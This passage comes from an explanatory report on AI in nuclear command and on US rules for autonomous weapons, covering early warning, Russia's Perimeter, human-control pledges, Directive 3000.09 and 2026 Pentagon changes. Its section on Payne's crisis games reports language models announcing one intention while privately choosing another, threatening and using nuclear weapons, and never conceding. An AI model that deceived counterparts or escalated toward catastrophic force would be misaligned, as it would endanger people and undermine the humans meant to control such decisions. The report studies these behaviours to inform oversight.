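| Communications | Research | Rerouting messages around damage or jamming | Whether a message arrived complete | Changing channels and decoding by hand |

Scharre and Depp give cybersecurity as their only example of progress within nuclear command. The need for it is growing because the United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital networks, which are easier to attack. Software can search far more network traffic than people can. But if it is also allowed to act on what it finds, it could disconnect a healthy computer and stop a valid order from reaching a launch crew. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing programs that defend networks autonomously. Officers would need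 to see what such a program has disconnected and know how to restore it.

AI analysis can also influence nuclear commanders indirectly. For example, if an image-analysis program reports that a rival has moved its mobile missiles out of their bases, a warning officer who hears this may be more likely to believe an alarm an hour later. The officer therefore needs to know how old the images are and whether a person has looked at them.

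The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will enter nuclear command first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The Missile Defense Agency has tried algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data, according to Hays. These trials do not show that AI now filters the warnings that reach NORAD's officers. If it did, the officers would face fewer false alarms but also get less practice. NORAD discussed 78 possible threats in 1979. Software that dismissed 95 per cent of them would have left about four for the year, shared among several shifts. Officers could make up for the lost practice by training on recordings of past alarms with the software's assessment hidden.

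Hays suggests that AI could help planners by simulating an adversary's reactions and pointing out options that staff have overlooked. A planner would still have to check what the program assumed about the adversary and whether it left out the option of waiting. Speed would also create a legal problem, because military lawyers review prepared strike options in advance and nobody would have reviewed one that software had just produced.

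Rerouting a message around a damaged link is fairly safe, because the codes still have to match when it arrives. Letting software repair or summarise a message would be much more dangerous, because a launch message is so short that a plausible guess at a missing group of characters could change its meaning. Crews should go on comparing the codes character by character.

Officials plan to use more AI but have given few details. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising its nuclear forces, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that his command is also inviting companies and universities to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance". Neither announcement shows that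 any particular function now relies on AI.

"Left of launch" operations aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they take off. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch and find weapons to disable. This remains an allegation about where the technology is heading. If it is correct, officers will have to judge predictions that are harder to check than any launch warning, because satellites and radars cannot confirm a launch that has not happened.

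### Perimeter and China

Russia inherited the best-known automated system in nuclear command, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who worked on it, described it as semi-automatic. The leadership would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

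Some popular accounts of Perimeter leave out the officers and describe a machine that would launch missiles by itself. Yarynich's version is more credible because he knew the system firsthand, although no public documents settle the matter. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. The functions Yarynich described need only sensors and fixed rules, so the system's existence is not evidence that Russia uses AI in nuclear command.

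The officers in the bunker would no longer wait for an order from the General Staff. They would have to judge whether it was silent because it had been destroyed or only because the links had failed, so they would need to practise reaching headquarters by other means. Perimeter might still make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

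ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, discusses the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia relies more on land-based missiles and has long feared an attack on its leadership, which would explain the difference. These reasons support making sure orders can get through after an attack, but they do not justify letting software decide whether an attack has happened.

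Much less is public about China. It has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon says China is now building the ability to launch on warning. Chinese warning crews would then have to make fast judgements that the older plan did not require. That would make AI that combines sensor data more attractive, but it does not show that China has fielded such tools.

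### What governments have promised

The main American law on the subject, Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which usually means an opinion rather than an enforceable duty. Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

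The words "in execution" leave a large gap. Suppose a program misreads sensor data, the president believes the warning and orders a launch, and two missileers turn their keys. The missileers have taken the positive human action that the policy requires to execute the president's decision.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, made a broader promise to Congress in 2025. According to Hays, he said a human would stay in the loop wherever an action was vital to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should cover warning and advice, but Cotton's testimony does not have the force of law.

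Congress may go further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June with provisions that emphasise human judgement in military AI. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the Senate's text would ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch. Committee approval does not make the ban law, and the ban as summarised would not cover AI advice given before the decision.

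The best-known international commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

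States have found it harder to agree on anything more detailed. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which calls for human control and oversight of such systems. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Their votes suggest that the two largest nuclear powers do not want the General Assembly to set rules for their command systems. The votes do not show that either country wants machines to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, since both had already promised to keep a human in control of that decision.

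Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, are another forum. Britain, France and the United States promised human control in a joint paper for the 2022 conference, and members met again in 2026. The conferences adopt a final document only if no member objects. Even a unanimous 2026 document could not have committed all nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

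All these promises establish who decides, but they do not guarantee that person any minimum time, information or training. For example, two warning centres could both keep a human in control under very different conditions. In one, a trained officer might have six minutes, see each sensor's data separately and be able to phone the radar sites. In the other, a new officer might have 20 seconds and see only a red box reading "attack confirmed".

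A more useful commitment would set a minimum time for review, require access to the original sensor data and make officers practise regularly without AI. Inspectors could also plant false recommendations to measure how often officers catch them. Governments may refuse to publish such rules because an enemy could exploit them, but they could still adopt them internally.

### Payne's crisis games

Little is known about the advice AI might give nuclear staff, so researchers have tested commercial language models in invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns.

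On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

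In 95 per cent of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling (alerts, threatening postures or demonstrations). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning the limited use of nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games. That second figure may be too high because it counts every action above a certain level on the scale, including some that don't involve using a weapon, such as a threat of strategic attack.

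All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level of escalation, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. Deadlines also seemed to change behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, and it escalated much further in them. If its six wins had been scattered at random among the 12 games, the chance that all of them would fall in the deadline games is

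C(8,6) ÷ C(12,6) = 28 ÷ 924 ≈ 3 per cent

This is suggestive, but Payne examined many patterns, and some would look unusual by chance. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not have been the cause.

The rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence that escalation worked. The prompts also described one leader as highly tolerant of risk and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. All three models played under the same rules, so the differences between them are more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use.

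The most useful finding for an officer is that good reasoning often led to a bad forecast. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. Its analysis included the possibility that desperation would overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic attack and won. Because the analysis included the right danger, an officer reading it might have trusted the wrong forecast more.

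The games do not show how real nuclear systems behave. The models were general-purpose ones playing national leaders, with no human staff to question them and no sensor data to judge. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every point. He also expected newer models to replace these soon. The developers of all three have since released newer ones, and researchers would have to run the games again to learn how those behave.

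### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues tested a simpler kind of advice on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied the wording and the country asking for advice. They ran each version five times on eight models from American and Chinese developers, with a fixed list of options to choose from, and collected about 380,000 answers.

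In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. These rates are much lower than in Payne's games, but the two studies measured different things. A single answer to one question cannot show the escalation that can build up through moves and countermoves over a long game.

The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that another run might contradict it. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain part of the variation, but the order of a list should not affect advice about nuclear war.

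Staff could run each question several times, changing the order of the options each time, and show the officer every answer. If the answers differ, staff should treat the question as open. This would be better than adjusting the model's settings to make it repeat itself more reliably, because a repeated answer can still be wrong.

The advice also varied by country, and seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers point out that such differences may be strategically sensible. The scenarios have no correct answers, so a low rate of nuclear recommendations does not show that a model is a good adviser. The model might give equally mild advice whatever the facts.

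### Better data or more pressure?

The strongest argument for AI in nuclear command is that it could catch what people miss. Software is unaffected by boredom or fatigue, and it can compare thousands of readings in the time an officer takes to read one screen. It could detect that a supposed missile matches sunlight on clouds, or that every alarm comes from one computer. Such checks might have exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 sooner.

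Faster analysis could save a few minutes at most, however. No software can make a radar detect a missile before it comes into view, and in 1979 officers needed less than six minutes to judge the attack false. Even so, a few minutes would be valuable to a president with so little time to think.

The procedure would determine whether the president got those minutes. Commanders might use them to double-check the warning, or they might demand a decision sooner. Rivals would feel the same pressure. Correll warned in August 2026 that AI could help adversaries speed up their targeting in ways that shorten decision times and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. Hays's recommendation that designers put resilience ahead of speed is sound, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not need to decide within minutes.

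A more serious objection is that if one program processes the data from every sensor, a single error can affect all the readings. Agreement among the sensors is then weak evidence of an attack, as agreement among the command posts' screens was in 1979, when they shared a source. The simplest protection is to keep at least one display that takes its data directly from a sensor.

An AI's confidence in an attack warning is also hard to verify. Forecasters can check a rain-prediction program against thousands of wet and dry days, but no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. Developers therefore have to train and test a warning program on test launches, space launches and simulations. Such a program might be especially good at recognising a simulated attack. If test data leaked onto live screens again, as in 1979, it could report an attack with very high confidence because the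 data looked exactly like its training examples.

Officers should treat a figure such as "99 per cent" as a measure of how closely the data match the system's training examples, not as the chance of war. Developers could train the system on known causes of false alarms, such as leaked exercise data, faulty chips and moonrise, which would help it handle them. For unfamiliar causes, the officer still needs the raw data, a telephone line to the sensor site and enough practice to be able to disagree with the system.

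## What the rules demand before an autonomous weapon is used

Promises to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons set no standard for that person's training, but American policy on autonomous weapons is more specific. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets requirements for testing, controls, procedures and training. Scharre (2023) writes in *Noteworthy* that it was the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. An officer checking whether a unit is fit to use an autonomous weapon could take most of a checklist from the directive, but would have to decide the pass marks because the directive doesn't set them.

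### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

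Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how people use it. A missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. If the crew ignores those procedures, the same missile could lock onto a target that nobody selected. A checker therefore has to look at what crews do as well as at the weapon's label. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

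The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers Maven, which does not fire anything itself. If so, the directive's training requirements did not protect the school at Minab.

Three senior officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter operational use. A substantial change to a weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

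Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis are used mostly for this kind of defense, so the exemption appears to cover the kind of system that has shot down friendly aircraft. It removes only the senior review, so the services must still test these weapons and certify their operators.

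### Six duties and the evidence for them

| Duty | Evidence that should satisfy a checker | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over the use of force | Exercises in which operators stop wrong attacks and allow right ones | Which level of judgement is "appropriate" |
| Realistic testing | Results from surroundings, targets and enemy tricks like those the unit expects | How many failures are acceptable |
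| An understandable interface | The unit's own operators can predict the weapon's next action and stop it | How quickly and reliably they must do so |
| Operator training | Each operator's results in unfamiliar scenarios | The pass mark, and how long a certification lasts |
| Doctrine and procedures | Written limits on area, time, targets and mode that match the tests | How closely the unit's conditions must match the test conditions |
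| Periodic review of training | Dated reviews that record what changed and why | The interval, and which events should bring a review forward |

In a hypothetical case, a unit defends an airfield with a gun that can shoot down drones automatically while an operator watches. The gun is exempt from the senior review, so the person who checks the crew may be the last to ask whether it is ready.

The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves "appropriate" undefined for a good reason: a crew facing ten drones in a minute cannot deliberate for as long as a staff planning a strike for next week. But a commander could then meet the requirement by declaring his own arrangement appropriate. The checker should ask him to list the decisions people make, such as when to switch on automatic mode and which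 part of the sky the gun covers, and then test whether they have the time and information to make them. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but it would also need a definition.

### How much testing is enough?

Tests must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. The main danger is an "unintended engagement", an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. The directive requires the services to reduce this risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission.

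The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of mistakes and no unit for measuring it. Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 look common or very rare depending on whether they are counted per shot, per friendly aircraft or per month, so a standard has to specify which unit it uses.

Suppose the airfield's commander will accept one wrong shot for every 1,000 civilian or friendly aircraft that come within range. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3,000 such encounters without a wrong shot to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the gun meets this standard. Simulations could supply most of them, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated aircraft resembled real ones.

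Under the directive, testers must check that each software update has not weakened critical safety features, and the Pentagon's operational testing office can require further trials. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Staffing later recovered in part, but with fewer independent testers, the services will probably evaluate more of their own weapons themselves.

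### Controls, certification and procedures

The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, show the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. A demonstration by the manufacturer's engineers proves little about whether it does so. The checker would learn more by putting an ordinary night-shift operator at a simulator, disabling a sensor without warning, and asking what the gun will do next. Such a test could have revealed the unnoticed equipment failure on the Gettysburg.

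The services must certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise judgement and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A course attendance list might satisfy that requirement. The senior review before fielding is stricter because it requires proof that the training works in practice, but it happens only once for each weapon and not at all for the airfield's gun. A checker should therefore ask for each operator's scores, including how often they blocked a correct shot.

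Software updates can also make a certification out of date. The directive requires the services to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct faults. An operator certified in March may therefore be supervising noticeably different software by June. The directive requires new tests after a change but does not expressly require retraining. The services could address this simply by recording the software version on each certificate and retraining operators whenever an update changes what the weapon will shoot at.

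Procedures need the same attention when a unit moves. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, training and approval. If the gun's crew trained in an empty desert and then moved to a coast full of light aircraft and hobby drones, the old procedures might be unsafe even though nothing on the gun has changed. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator.

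The services must review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including how an enemy might exploit them. The directive sets no interval, so a review every ten years would technically comply. A yearly review, with an extra one after any near miss, software update or new enemy tactic, would be much safer.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News saw it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A new chapter on the future says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

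The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. It warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if the forecast proves right, operators will need different training, with less practice starting attacks and more catching a rare mistake.

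On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review of the new version every year. It is unclear whether the secretary met the deadline. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, so it is also unclear what any new version requires on training.

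The memorandum also gave officials until early October to develop and introduce an AI curriculum covering what current systems can and cannot do, and to submit standard methods for testing AI. A general course would not teach the airfield's crew which objects their gun tends to misidentify as drones. The test methods could be more useful if they cover the operator and the machine together.

After the order to update the directive, Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. AP quoted Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, as saying that he could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but that people would first need to be confident it would direct violence only where they intended.

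### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and other robotic weapons through the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach an initial working capability by 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

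The part of the plan most relevant to training is the creation of new career fields in robotics. The team's memorandum of 30 November set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services to create them. These career fields could prevent the turnover that left Patriot batteries short of experienced operators, but only if people stay with one kind of weapon for years.

In a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, the team's leaders also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which ones to buy in quantity. This is better than relying on a manufacturer's claims. Exercises provide the best evidence on mistakes, because the organisers know which targets are real. In combat, a unit can usually count the drones it shot down, but it may never learn that one belonged to a civilian.

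Independent testing could be harder under the new arrangements. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force that will handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own power to run operational tests. Testers who work closely with crews can find problems early, but an organisation meant to field weapons quickly also has a reason to pass those weapons in testing.

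The command may not take this form. The president could create it under existing law, according to National Law Review, although its special buying powers may need legislation. But Vincent reports that the command itself requires congressional approval. Support in Congress looked weak by December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

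### Ten projects under review

On 14 October, GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports its main results. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. The ten included surveillance and decision-support tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

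Six officials said that their teams had found risks in using the system in operations. A team that has found a risk can reduce it, and the other four may not have looked hard enough, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. More worryingly, three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after fielding. The directive requires a monitoring plan before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. Four officials also said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles.

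GAO's survey is evidence that these gaps exist, but ten projects are too few to show how common they are. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, finding gaps in three of the ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The principles come from a 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished it from a binding department instruction. The division that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to clarify who is responsible for overseeing AI and to deal with the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

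Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to follow a responsible AI plan from 2022. GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 tasks unfinished in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times. The Pentagon had been counting completed tasks without measuring whether they made AI systems more trustworthy, so completing all 64 would not prove that an operator could supervise a weapon safely.

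### British, NATO and UN rules

Britain and NATO also rely on broad principles. British policy from 2022 calls for human involvement, at a level that suits the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is close to the American wording, and compliance is equally hard to grade. NATO's 2021 principles include lawfulness, accountability, reliability and "governability", which covers the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. They set no minimum score for operators, so allies in a multinational unit could serve together after taking very different tests.

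UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Government experts have discussed the issue for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Their mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

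### Faster fielding or proof first

Hegseth argues for speed because an enemy will not wait for the Pentagon's committees. In January he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The war in Ukraine supports part of his case, as drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A base may lose people if it has no working defence while officials finish their reviews.

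The Pentagon has applied this reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. Avoiding duplicate reviews saves time with little downside. Officials must give written reasons for refusing a request, but the announcement mentions no such duty for approving one, which could make them reluctant to refuse.

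Autonomy is also most useful when an enemy jams the link between a weapon and its operator, because a drone that needs permission to fire becomes useless when it loses contact. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts this argument but points out that nobody can then correct the drone's mistakes, and that modern machine-learning systems can fail without warning in surroundings unlike their training data. The group wants Congress to act before the armed forces depend on such weapons.

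One of its proposals is a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The exemption is necessary because if 60 drones attacked at once, one operator spending five seconds on each would need five minutes, and a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 12.5 kilometres in that time.

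A five-second minimum would prevent instant approval but would rarely allow a real check. Even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had longer. The exemption would also mean that the minimum did not apply to most air defences. A minimum would help most in planned attacks, where it could be much longer.

The group's other main proposal is to certify systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to document their tests, the data they used, known faults and suitable uses. This would give trainers a list of faults to teach, which Patriot crews lacked in 2003. The certification would not cover the people who supervise the system.

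The Pentagon could prove that operators are competent before a large purchase if it bought in stages. It could buy a few weapons, train ordinary soldiers on the course it plans to use for everyone, and test them in exercises that mix valid targets with civilian and friendly ones. If the soldiers could not reach a set standard, the manufacturer would have to improve the controls, or the service would have to improve the course, before the main order. The Pentagon could collect this evidence through Project Agincourt's competitions without adding another committee. The delay would be weeks or months, which could lead to deaths in a war, so commanders should be able to use the first weapons early under tighter limits on where and when they fire.
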